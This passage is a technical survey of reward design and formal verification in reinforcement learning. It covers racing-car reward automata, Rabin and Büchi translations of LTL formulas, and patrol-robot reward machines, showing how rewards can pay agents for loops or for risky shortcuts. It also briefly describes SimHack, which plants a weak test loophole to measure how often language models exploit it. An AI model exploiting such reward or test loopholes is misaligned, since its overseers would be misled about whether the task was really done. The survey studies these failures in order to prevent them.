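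Mallozzi and colleagues tried this on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The car's goals were to stay in the middle of the road, drive at 100 km/h on straight stretches and slower in curves, avoid damage, avoid getting stuck, and keep away from other cars. The automaton for the first goal has four states: in the centre, at the limit of the road, off the road to the left, and off it to the right. Its reward depends on the distance from the centre, and the car loses more if it keeps steering the wrong way. The whole reward had 6 automata with 21 states. (The goals as listed would need eight automata, a difference that the paper does not explain.)

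In the second step, the designer writes requirements in timed computation tree logic. Mallozzi and colleagues needed only one operator, AG, which means "on every path and in every state". For example, AG(x > 20 ⇒ reward < 0) requires a negative reward whenever x is above 20. If a requirement fails, UPPAAL returns a counterexample, and the designer corrects the automata and checks them again. Mallozzi and colleagues report that this helped them fix mistakes in their rewards, but they do not describe any.

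UPPAAL also needs a source of inputs for the automata. The designer gives each signal, such as speed or road position, a range and a step size, and adds a simple automaton that can produce the values on that grid. As described, these input automata contain no physics, so the modeled car could go from a standstill to 100 km/h between two readings, or jump from one side of the road to the other. This does no harm for requirements about single readings, because a reward that has the right sign for every combination of values on the grid also has the right sign for those a real car can produce, except for values that fall between the grid points.

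The third step translates the automata into a monitor, a Java program generated by the tool LARVA. Guards and updates carry over directly, and clocks become timers. In the fourth step, the monitor runs alongside the learning algorithm, follows the car from state to state and sends the rewards. The proof covers the UPPAAL automata, so it applies to the rewards in training only if the translation is faithful. Mallozzi and colleagues give rules for the translation but do not prove it correct.

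### Two published properties

They printed two of the properties they verified. The first is about speed on a straight road. In words, the speed reward should be negative if the car deviates from its target speed by more than 10 km/h. The formula, with shortened variable names, is

AG(straight ∧ (goal − speed > 10) ⇒ speedReward < 0)

This formula restricts the reward only when the car is too slow. At 85 km/h the difference is 15, so the reward has to be negative. At 130 km/h the difference is −30, so the condition is false and the formula allows any reward, including a bonus for speeding.

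The second property is meant to ensure that good driving pays. If the car is in the centre of a straight road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of the target speed, the total reward should be positive:

AG(centre ∧ straight ∧ noDamage ∧ (speedError < 10) ∧ (goal − speed > 10) ⇒ totalReward > 0)

The paper does not define the speed error. If it is the gap between the target and the actual speed, one condition requires it to be below 10 and the other above 10. No state meets both, so the property is vacuously true, and UPPAAL would confirm it even if the reward were −1 in every state. If the speed error is instead the speed minus the target, a car that is more than 10 km/h too slow meets both conditions, and the formula requires a positive reward for driving too slowly. Under either definition, the formula does not match its description in words.

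This is a reading of the printed formula, which may simply contain a misprint. Deleting the last condition and taking the speed error as an absolute value gives the intended requirement, and Mallozzi and colleagues may well have run that version. But UPPAAL's answer would be "satisfied" for the vacuous version too, so the answer alone cannot reveal the mistake. (There are automatic methods for detecting vacuous properties, which a later section covers.)

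### What the training runs measured

Mallozzi and colleagues then compared their reward with an existing one for the same simulator:

R = V cos θ − V sin θ − V |TrackPos|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and TrackPos is its distance from the track's axis. The three terms are meant to reward forward speed and penalise sideways speed and distance from the centre. The results below are averages over 100 training runs, each lasting until the agent had learned to drive and completed 20 laps.

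| | Benchmark, no opponents | UPPAAL reward, no opponents | Benchmark, opponents | UPPAAL reward, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| In the centre | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

With the UPPAAL reward, the agent needed fewer episodes and stayed in the centre more. But with opponents on the track, it was stuck more often than under the benchmark, even though the UPPAAL reward penalises being stuck. Mallozzi and colleagues thought the reward could be improved further for races with other cars.

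We can't tell from these figures whether the verification helped, because no run used an unverified version of the same automata. Time in the centre is also a doubtful measure of good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) mentions a racing study by Jaritz and colleagues in which the cars did not find the best line, partly because their reward kept them in the middle of the track.

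The benchmark formula, as printed, has an error that a check of single readings would find. The sideways term has no absolute value, so it penalises angling the car to one side and rewards angling it to the other. A centred car receives V for driving straight ahead, 0 at 45 degrees to one side, and about 1.41V at 45 degrees to the other. This may be another misprint, but if a designer used UPPAAL to check that no angle gives a higher reward than driving straight, it would return an angle that does as a counterexample.

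### The right reward at each step can still pay for a cycle

These checks establish the sign or size of the reward for every input on the grid. They can catch a reversed sign, a forgotten case, or a weight so large that the other goals barely affect the reward. They don't establish how much reward a policy can collect over time, because that depends on which inputs can follow one another.

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) describes a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Zhou and Li write the reward as a short program with blanks for the amounts, which an algorithm fills in from demonstrations. They warn that if the penalty for dropping the key is smaller than the reward for picking it up, the agent will pick it up and drop it repeatedly and never go to the goal.

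Suppose that picking up the key gives a reward of 1, dropping it gives a penalty of 0.5, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that picks up the key and reaches the goal ten steps later earns 1 + 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.70. An agent that picks up and drops the key forever earns about 2.89, the same as the cleaning robot that kept spilling under machine B with a penalty of 0.5. Yet the reward passes every obvious check of single steps, since picking up the key is rewarded, dropping it is penalized, and nothing has a higher reward than reaching the goal.

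Zhou and Li let the designer impose constraints on the blanks. One requires that no other reward exceed the reward for the goal, and the numbers above satisfy it. Another is meant to penalise dropping an unused key. To make the cycle unprofitable, a constraint has to link that penalty to the reward for picking up the key, for example by making the penalty at least as large. The designer can write this constraint without a model of the grid, but has to think of the cycle first.

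A program could instead search the reward machine for cycles with a positive total reward, which is a standard graph problem, but many such cycles are intentional. The coffee machine in the first section gives a reward of 1 for every round trip, and *RM-VLM* (2026) has a language model write reward machines from a prompt that includes an instruction to return to the initial state and give a reward of 1 for each completed cycle. The search would be even less informative for the racing car. The inputs can take any value, so the car can keep the best possible reading forever, and the total reward would appear unlimited for good and bad reward machines alike. To tell them apart, we would have to know whether a car can keep collecting reward without completing a lap, which depends on the physics.

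The formula alone settles the question for one kind of reward, potential-based shaping, in which the designer assigns a number φ(s) to each state and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the ordinary reward for a move from s to s′. Suppose φ is 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The added reward is then 0.9 for picking up the key, −1 for dropping it, and −0.1 for each step of holding it. Dropping the key and picking it up again adds −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. Holding it for the same two steps adds −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.19, so the agent gains nothing from the cycle.

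Over an infinite run the added terms cancel, leaving only −φ of the starting state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that such shaping therefore leaves the ranking of all behaviours unchanged if they start from the same distribution of states. The guarantee covers only what the designer adds, so any loophole already in the ordinary reward stays. Designers do not seem to use the guarantee much. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 publications on autonomous driving used shaping, and none of the eight they examined closely discussed such a guarantee.

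### Comparing whole drives

A designer who has no model of the environment can still add up the reward for a few drives written by hand. Several of the eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues propose work this way. In one, they compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which any sensible person would prefer. The crash earned the higher total under seven of the nine published rewards for which they could calculate both totals. This can happen even when a reward penalises every collision, because the progress made before the crash may outweigh the penalty.

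Even the right order can hide a poor trade-off. In an example that Muslimani and colleagues use, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If a policy succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected return is 10p − 50(1 − p), which is above 0 whenever p exceeds 5/6. The reward ranks the three drives correctly, yet it favours driving over staying parked even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards. Not one of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

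Another of their checks is for loopholes, such as a car driving in circles to collect a reward for progress. They suggest taking a drive with the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total rewards of the two drives. This works only once somebody has seen or imagined the bad drive. They found no blatant loops in the published work on driving, perhaps because the designers had already noticed and removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward.

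Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks. They considered it impractical to verify by hand that a driving reward never encourages unwanted behaviour, because driving is so complex. They point out that a car receives some common rewards for distance or speed even when it drives away from its destination.

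Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of drives into a score. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and a program compares each ranking with the one implied by the returns. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose rewards that produced good policies 41 percent more often when they had access to the score. But a reward whose ranking matches the person's on nine pairs out of ten scores 0.8 whatever the tenth pair is, and a loop that nobody put in the sample doesn't affect the score.

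### Checks of machine-written rewards

Few later studies seem to have run a model checker on a reward by itself, as the racing-car study did, and the preprints of 2025 and 2026 include no clear example for reward machines. Such checks are needed more now that language models write rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model for rewards in three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. An extremely detailed description of the desired reward often produced no better result than no description at all.

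Their own method collects preferences between imagined trajectories and fits the reward to them. It draws the trajectories at random from estimated ranges of features, such as the number of critical cases or the strictness of a lockdown. As with UPPAAL's inputs, some combinations may be impossible. The resulting rewards matched the intended ones better on trajectories from the simulators, but that comparison again covers only a sample of trajectories, so it cannot rule out a loophole.

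In *ARM-FM* (2025), the reviewer is a language model that checks a candidate reward machine against a list of points. One is whether the machine handles every possible change in the relevant facts, which an ordinary program could decide exactly. Another is whether the size of the rewards allows reward hacking. No reviewer can decide this from the machine alone, for the same reason as with the key, so the language model's approval is at best an informed guess.

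Other recent methods run or sample an agent. *RHyVE* (2026) uses "verification" to mean short training runs that start from the same partly trained policy, each with a different candidate reward. Its rankings of the rewards were unreliable while the policy was still weak. Before reinforcement learning begins, *SimHack* (2026) estimates how often a language model will exploit a programming task. The reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the experimenters planted as a loophole. A model checker could find this flaw immediately by looking for a case where the code earns the 3 points but fails the real tests. However, it could not measure how likely a particular language model is to produce such code, so the experimenters drew up to 1,024 samples for each problem.

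## Formulas converted to rewards: two small counterexamples

In the grid world with the key, the loophole came from the amounts that a person chose for the rewards. A designer can avoid choosing amounts by writing the task as an LTL formula, which is simply true or false of a run. But a learning algorithm needs a number at every step, so somebody has to convert the formula into rewards. The conversion can create a loophole even if the formula expresses exactly what the designer wants. (A later section deals with formulas that are too weak to begin with.)

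A designer who has the complete MDP can skip the conversion, because a model checker can use the product to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The conversion matters when the transition probabilities are unknown and an agent has to learn by trial and error. The conversion is difficult because a formula such as G F office depends on the whole infinite run, whereas rewards arrive one step at a time.

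*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) uses two policies to illustrate the difficulty. A steady policy always produces an accepting transition every ten steps. A gambling policy has a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never producing any. The steady policy is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the steady policy earns an average of 0.1 per step and the gambling policy earns 0.5.

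### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) gives an early method for converting formulas to rewards for agents that learn without estimating transition probabilities. The method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and forms its product with the MDP. For a given Rabin pair, the agent loses R₋ for every transition in the "finitely often" set, gains R₊ for every transition in the "infinitely often" set, and receives 0 otherwise. For F G docked, the agent gains R₊ for each step in the dock and loses R₋ for each step outside it.

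An automaton with several pairs yields one reward function for each pair. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, there is at least one pair for which every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies the formula with probability 1. The claim requires the discount factor to be close enough to 1 and R₋ to be large enough compared with R₊. They tried the method on a traffic-control problem and reported reasonable results even for a formula that no policy could satisfy with probability 1.

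Hahn and colleagues found two flaws in this claim and built a small example for each. Both examples use the average reward per step, because a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close to 1 also has the highest average reward.

### Four cells and a choice made too early

The first example is a grid of four cells, with the robot starting in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. In every cell, the robot can "rest", which keeps it there, or "go". Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

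(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b

To satisfy the formula, the robot must settle in g₀ or settle in g₁, and never enter b. It can do this with probability 1 by going once, landing in g₀ or g₁, and resting there forever.

A Rabin automaton for this formula needs only two states, "safe" and "trap", and moves permanently to the trap when it reads b. Under the pair that represents settling in g₀, the robot gains R₊ for each step in g₀ and loses R₋ for every other step, including every step after it has entered b. The other pair does the same for g₁.

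Suppose we train the robot on the pair for g₀, and its first move takes it to g₁. It has already succeeded and only needs to rest. But the robot receives R₋ at every step it rests in g₁, the same as in the trap, so it loses nothing by moving on and risking b. The reward-optimal policy is to keep going until it reaches g₀.

Let x be the probability that this policy reaches g₀ from the start without entering b. The first move reaches g₀ with probability p. Otherwise the robot is in g₁, and its next move takes it to b with probability p or back to the start with probability 1 − p, where its chance is x again. So

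x = p + (1 − p)²x

Since 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), the solution is x = 1/(2 − p). Swapping p and 1 − p gives 1/(1 + p) for the g₁ pair. At p = 1/2 both are 2/3, so whichever pair the designer picks, the robot enters the forbidden cell in a third of all runs. For other values of p, one pair gives a higher value, but neither reaches 1.

A larger penalty makes the problem worse. The table compares the two policies for the g₀ pair at p = 1/2, with R₊ = 1 and R₋ = 10.

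| Policy | Ends in g₀ | Ends in g₁ | Enters b | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go once, then rest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −4.50 |
| Keep going until g₀ | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −2.67 |

The gap between the two averages is (R₊ + R₋)/6, so the risky policy's advantage grows with the penalty. Given p, a model checker would expose the flaw by computing the largest probability of a violation under an optimal policy, one of the queries from the cleaning robot example. With G ¬b as the constraint, that probability is 1/3.

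Adding the rewards for the two pairs would repair this grid, because the penalty in the trap would then be twice the penalty for resting in g₁. But it would not work in general. A run that satisfies one pair and incurs the other pair's penalty at every step averages R₊ − R₋. A run that violates both pairs, but only once every ten steps, averages at least −0.2R₋. If the penalty is large enough, the run that violates both pairs earns more.

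### Frequent reward against certain success

The second example has the formula G ¬b ∧ G F g, or "never enter a blue cell, and visit green cells infinitely often". A deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this formula, so there is only one pair, whose "finitely often" set is empty, and the designer cannot pick the wrong one. From the starting cell, one action leads to certain success, while a second action leads to the better of its two outcomes with probability p. Hahn and colleagues showed that when p exceeds 1/2, the policy with the best average reward takes the second action and no longer satisfies the formula with certainty.

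We can see why on a simplified map with the same threshold. On the safe route, the robot alternates forever between a green cell and a plain one. On the risky route, it reaches a green cell where it can rest forever with probability p, and otherwise lands in a blue cell. If each accepting transition pays 1, the safe route averages 1/2 and the risky route averages p. At p = 0.9, the policy that fails one time in ten earns 0.9, and the policy that never fails earns 0.5. (The next section turns this example into an office patrol.)

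A designer could try to fix the scheme by adding the trap's transitions to the "finitely often" set, which would not change the runs that the automaton accepts. With R₊ = 1, the risky route then averages p − (1 − p)R₋, so the penalty R₋ has to exceed (p − 1/2)/(1 − p), which is 4 at p = 0.9 and 49 at p = 0.99. The designer does not know p, and no fixed penalty is large enough for every p.

Even this fix fails if the risk is a dead end without green cells instead of a blue cell. The formula G F g allows any number of steps between visits to green, so an automaton for it cannot treat a single step onto a non-green cell as a violation.

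### Choosing late and counting once

Hahn and colleagues' repair has two parts, one for each counterexample. For the four-cell counterexample, they replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This type of automaton has an initial part and a deterministic final part, which contains all the accepting transitions. The automaton they use makes only one nondeterministic choice, when it jumps from the initial part to the final part.

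For the four cells, the initial part can be a single state, "undecided". The final part has two states, "settled in g₀" and "settled in g₁", each with an accepting loop for its own label, and a trap for everything else. In the product, the jump becomes an extra choice for the agent, which can go once, see where it has landed, and then commit to that cell. With the Rabin rewards, the designer had to make this choice before training.

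An agent cannot exploit the extra choice, because every run that the automaton accepts satisfies the formula. Jumping at the wrong moment can only lower the agent's chance of being accepted. Some limit-deterministic automata still require guesses about future random events, but Hahn and colleagues use a translation that avoids this.

The remaining part of the repair makes the frequency of accepting transitions irrelevant. It adds a sink state to the product and picks a number ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and the probabilities of its original destinations are multiplied by ζ. The agent's only aim is to reach the sink, without discounting. After n accepting transitions, a run has avoided the sink with probability ζⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions therefore reaches the sink with probability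 1, whether they occur at every step or once in a thousand steps.

This resembles the random stopping that replaced the discount factor for the cleaning robot, but here only accepting transitions can end the run, so waiting carries no penalty. On the simplified map, the safe route now reaches the sink with probability 1 and the risky route with probability p.

The remaining source of error is that a run can pass some accepting transitions and reach the sink by luck, getting full credit before it would have hit a dead end. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and its failing runs contain no accepting transitions. A second policy always passes exactly 20 accepting transitions and then gets stuck forever. With ζ = 0.85, the second policy reaches the sink with probability 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 0.96, and beats the first policy's 0.9. With ζ = 0.99, the second policy's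 probability falls to about 0.18.

Hahn and colleagues bound this error. Let a be the probability that a memoryless policy in the product satisfies the acceptance condition, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters the set of states where it will stay. The probability of reaching the sink is then between a and a + (1 − ζ)f. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best value of a and the next best. If ζ is so close to 1 that (1 − ζ)f is smaller than this gap for every such policy, a policy most likely to reach the sink is also most likely to satisfy the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only such policies reach the sink with probability 1.

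### What the experiments tested

Hahn and colleagues implemented the construction in a tool, Mungojerrie. It reads MDPs written in PRISM's language, builds the product with the sink, and lets standard learning algorithms train on it. Mungojerrie also contains a model checker, which has full access to the MDP and can therefore check what the learner found.

They tested 21 models, including both counterexamples and two models from Sadigh and colleagues. The largest was a traffic network with 122 states and an automaton with 9 states. For each one, the model checker confirmed the maximum probability of success that the learner had computed. In 19 models that maximum was 1, so every ζ works in theory. Only the other two, with maxima of 0.5 and 0.823, tested whether ζ was high enough to rank imperfect policies correctly.

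An agent can know the correct value of every action and still not know which one to take. Suppose a product has one state and two actions, one with an accepting loop and the other with a non-accepting loop. Both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting loop now can still take the accepting one later. An agent that always chose the non-accepting loop would never succeed. Mungojerrie avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value, so the agent takes the accepting loop infinitely often with probability 1.

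One model, "deferred", shows that a low ζ can mislead learning even if some policy succeeds with certainty. It has 41 states and one decision, between actions a and b. Action a leads to a chain of accepting transitions, after which no more occur, so it always fails. Action b leads to a chain without accepting transitions, after which they recur forever, so it always succeeds. In theory, b has the higher value for every ζ. But if a's chain had 20 accepting transitions and ζ were 0.5, a run would miss the sink with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. A learner working from samples could not distinguish this from always reaching the sink.

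The experiment showed this effect when Hahn and colleagues trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five repetitions. At low ζ, the learner estimated the same value for both actions and mixed them, and the model checker computed a success probability of 0.5 for the resulting policy. This probability jumped to 1 as ζ rose. The learner's estimate for action a did not fall to its true value of 0 until ζ reached 0.9999.

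Such a high ζ makes learning slow. At 0.9999, a run passes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink, and an 80-step episode reaches it less than 1 percent of the time even if every step is accepting. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) makes rewards arrive earlier by giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition until the run enters the sink. The expected total reward is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

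An equivalent method leaves out the sink and gives a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third, and so on. Rewards shrink only when the agent receives one, rather than at every step as in ordinary discounting. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a similar mechanism with two discount factors, one for accepting states and one closer to 1 for all other states.

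### Which translations preserve the best policies

All these repairs require a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked whether any translation can avoid this dependence. They call a translation optimality-preserving if, for any transition probabilities, every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula. The translation may depend on the states, actions and labels, but not on the probabilities.

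With discounted rewards, no such translation exists even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose a quick route reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches it. A slow route has a 1 percent chance of reaching the goal at each step, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the expected return is 0.9 for the quick route and about 0.50 for the slow one, so maximising the reward selects the route that can fail. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 raises the slow route's expected return to 0.99, but that return falls to about 0.09 if the chance of reaching the goal is only 1 in 100,000 per step.

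Alur and colleagues proved that for any reward machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities that cause this failure. Their proof also covers rewards with unlimited memory, so a larger machine does not help. They add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for "always" formulas.

Average rewards work better. For "eventually reach the goal", a machine can give a reward of 1 for every step after the robot reaches the goal. The long-run average is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of success. For G ¬spill, the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step until the first spill.

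The same idea fails for G F office if the machine reads only labels, because a machine with finitely many states cannot track arbitrarily long gaps between visits. If a robot visits the office once every million steps, its average reward is almost the same as if it had stopped visiting. Its average must therefore be lower than that of a robot that visits at every step in, say, 99.9% of runs and never visits in the rest, even though the first robot satisfies the formula with certainty. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could succeed.

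### No fixed number of samples is enough

Even a perfect translation would leave the problem of learning from a limited number of samples. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With a chosen probability, all but at most N of the policies such an algorithm outputs are nearly optimal, where N depends on the number of states and actions and on the desired accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities.

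Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has this guarantee for all formulas of the form "always safe". To illustrate the argument, suppose a robot has to choose one of two ledges to stand on forever. It never slips on the first, but on the second it slips with a probability of one in a million at each step. The probability of never slipping is therefore 1 on the first ledge and 0 on the second, but after 1,000 trial steps the robot has almost certainly seen no slip on either. It needs far more steps, and for any fixed number of steps, there is a slipping probability so small that the robot still couldn't reliably tell the ledges apart. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a very late slip, like the cleaning robot's late spills, hardly affects the return.

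According to Alur and colleagues, a concurrent paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. For example, "no spill in the first ten steps" is finitary, but "never spill", "eventually finish" and "infinitely often at the office" are not.

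Extra knowledge about the MDP can restore a guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives a PAC algorithm for temporal-logic tasks. According to Alur and colleagues, the algorithm assumes that the designer knows which transitions have a probability above zero. This knowledge would be enough on the ledges, because the robot would know that it can slip on only one of them. Other methods need a lower bound on the smallest positive probability in the MDP.

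### An exact translation to average rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives an optimality-preserving translation from every LTL formula to a reward machine that reads states and actions and uses average rewards. The translation doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. The reward machine needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and then drive around forever. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that does this gets the same long-run average as a car that drives around in the same way but never visits the station.

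To make the construction easier to follow, we first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Suppose a robot must visit the office infinitely often in a building where it can always get back there. The construction fixes one action for each state so that a robot taking these actions keeps returning to the office. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step while the robot follows these actions. If the robot deviates, the machine gives a reward of 0 from then on. Rewarding every step inside the building would not work, because the robot could then wait in the hall forever.

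If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition the robot has made and works out the prescribed actions from that record. A robot that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it by discovering a new transition. A robot that keeps taking the same actions will almost surely see all their possible outcomes eventually, so mistakes in the record do not affect the long-run average.

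Under this reward, no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula. The reward can underrate a policy, because a robot that satisfies the formula without following the prescribed actions may earn nothing. But for every policy, there is one that follows the prescribed actions and earns an average reward at least as high as the first policy's probability of success. Together, these facts rule out the kind of loophole found in the Rabin rewards, even for nearly optimal policies. A policy that averages at least 0.99 violates the formula with probability at most 0.01, a guarantee that Machine D for the cleaning robot lacked.

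The drawback is that the machine is exponentially large, because it may have to record any set of transitions. The four-cell grid has 12 possible moves, one for each "rest" and two for each "go", so there can be up to 4,096 different records before counting the automaton's states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine about the size of the automaton is enough.

The 2024 paper also shows that an algorithm can learn optimal policies for all LTL formulas in the limit, which settles another question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and an accuracy of 1/k, and allows a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy is optimal. This doesn't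 contradict the result about PAC guarantees, because nobody can predict when that round will come or recognise it when it does.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) still describes existing methods that guarantee optimal policies for LTL tasks as impractical, because it is unclear how to choose their parameters and they need too many samples. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) derived tighter bounds for the parameters and added a counter of accepting states to the product so that rewards can depend on the count.

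Shao and Kwiatkowska also used PRISM to compute the learned policy's probability of satisfying the original formula. Earlier experiments had often judged a policy by its reward or estimated value, which cannot reveal a faulty conversion. In the four-cell grid, the PRISM check would return 2/3 for a policy that looks optimal by its reward. The check requires a model of the environment, which the researchers had because they built the test environments themselves.

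## A patrolling robot: a reward machine that pays for risk

In the previous section, a faulty conversion of a formula favoured a route that fails one time in ten over a route that never fails. A hand-written reward machine can have the same fault, even if each of its rewards looks sensible. Hahn and colleagues show this in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* with an example adapted from one of their counterexamples to the Rabin rewards.

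A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. The reward machine has five states. It moves through the first four as the robot reaches A, B, C and D in that order, and from the fifth it gives a reward of 1 at the next step and starts the round again. A dangling electrical wire blocks the corridor between A and B. The robot can walk from A to B the long way, through D and C, and then retrace its steps. It can also try to fix the wire. With probability 4/5 this works and opens the corridor permanently. Otherwise the attempt permanently disables the robot.

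The designer wants the robot to keep patrolling, which in LTL is G F "round completed". The long way satisfies this with probability 1, and the repair with probability 4/5. But the repair has the higher expected discounted reward, because the rounds are shorter afterwards.

### Why the repair pays

We can calculate the incentive on our own simplified floor plan, which has four equal sides. Without the repair, a round goes A–D–C–B–C–D–A and covers six sides. After a successful repair, it covers four. When the discount factor is close to 1, the better policy is the one with the higher average reward per side. The long way earns 1/6 per side. If q is the chance of damage, the repair earns (1 − q)/4 per side on average. The repair is therefore better whenever q is below 1/3, and 1/5 is well below that.

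For smaller discount factors, we assume that each side takes five steps, that each return to A earns a reward of 1, and that the robot attempts the repair at the start, with the attempt taking no time. The discounted return is then γ³⁰/(1 − γ³⁰) for the long way and 0.8 × γ²⁰/(1 − γ²⁰) for the repair. The last column of the table shows how large the penalty for damage must be before the repair is no longer better than the long way.

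| Discount factor | Return, long way | Return, repair | Repair pays if the chance of damage is below | Penalty needed at 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 2.84 | 3.59 | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 0.34 | 34 |
| 0.9999 | 333 | 400 | 0.33 | 334 |

Raising the discount factor makes the robot slightly more careful, but no discount factor removes the incentive to take risks. For a task such as "eventually reach the goal", a discount factor close enough to 1 favours the surest route, because the robot is rewarded only once. The patrolling robot is rewarded repeatedly, so a faster round can make up for a lower chance of survival.

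The penalty is also awkward to set. The machine needs an extra label for damage, since it reads only the names of rooms. The amount then has to grow roughly as 1/(30(1 − γ)), because the robot pays the penalty once but benefits from shorter rounds for as long as the discount factor lets it look ahead. Suppose a designer finds that a penalty of 5 works at 0.99 and later raises the discount factor to 0.999 for some unrelated reason. The robot will go back to repairing the wire. (The cleaning robot's machine B did not have this problem. It charged for every spill, so a penalty of 1 was enough at any discount factor below 1.)

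The required penalty also depends on the chance of damage. If that chance were 1/100 instead of 1/5, the penalty would have to exceed 160 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The queries used for the cleaning robot also expose the loophole here when they are run on a model of the office. An optimal policy achieves a return of 3.59 but stops patrolling with probability 1/5. The best return for a policy that is certain to keep patrolling is 2.84.

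Hahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between maximising the expected reward and maximising the probability of a positive reward. This distinction isn't quite right, because the designer cares about the probability that the rounds never stop. A robot that completes one safe round and then attempts the repair is certain to earn a positive reward, but it still has a one-in-five chance of ending up out of action.

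### Probability first, reward second

Their remedy is to state the two aims separately and rank them. In an omega-regular reward machine, the designer also marks some transitions as accepting, as in a Büchi automaton. ("Omega-regular" describes the properties of infinite runs that Büchi automata can recognise, including everything LTL can express.) The agent first maximises the probability that accepting transitions occur infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then looks for the highest discounted return.

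For the patrol, Hahn and colleagues mark the transition that ends a round. However much reward it earns, any policy that might attempt the repair now ranks below taking the long way, even if it delays the attempt for a thousand steps. The first comparison uses an undiscounted probability, so a late failure counts as much as an early one.

The reward still matters for choosing among the policies that remain. In another of their examples, a robot has to bring mail and coffee to an office, in either order. The accepting transitions ensure that both keep arriving, and the rewards favor fetching the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

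If the model is known, an algorithm can solve the problem in stages. It starts by using the deletion procedure from the first section to find the product states from which some policy satisfies the Büchi condition with probability 1. In the patrol, this first stage is enough to solve the problem. The robot can't complete a round after it breaks, so the algorithm deletes the broken states, and then deletes the repair because it might lead to one of them.

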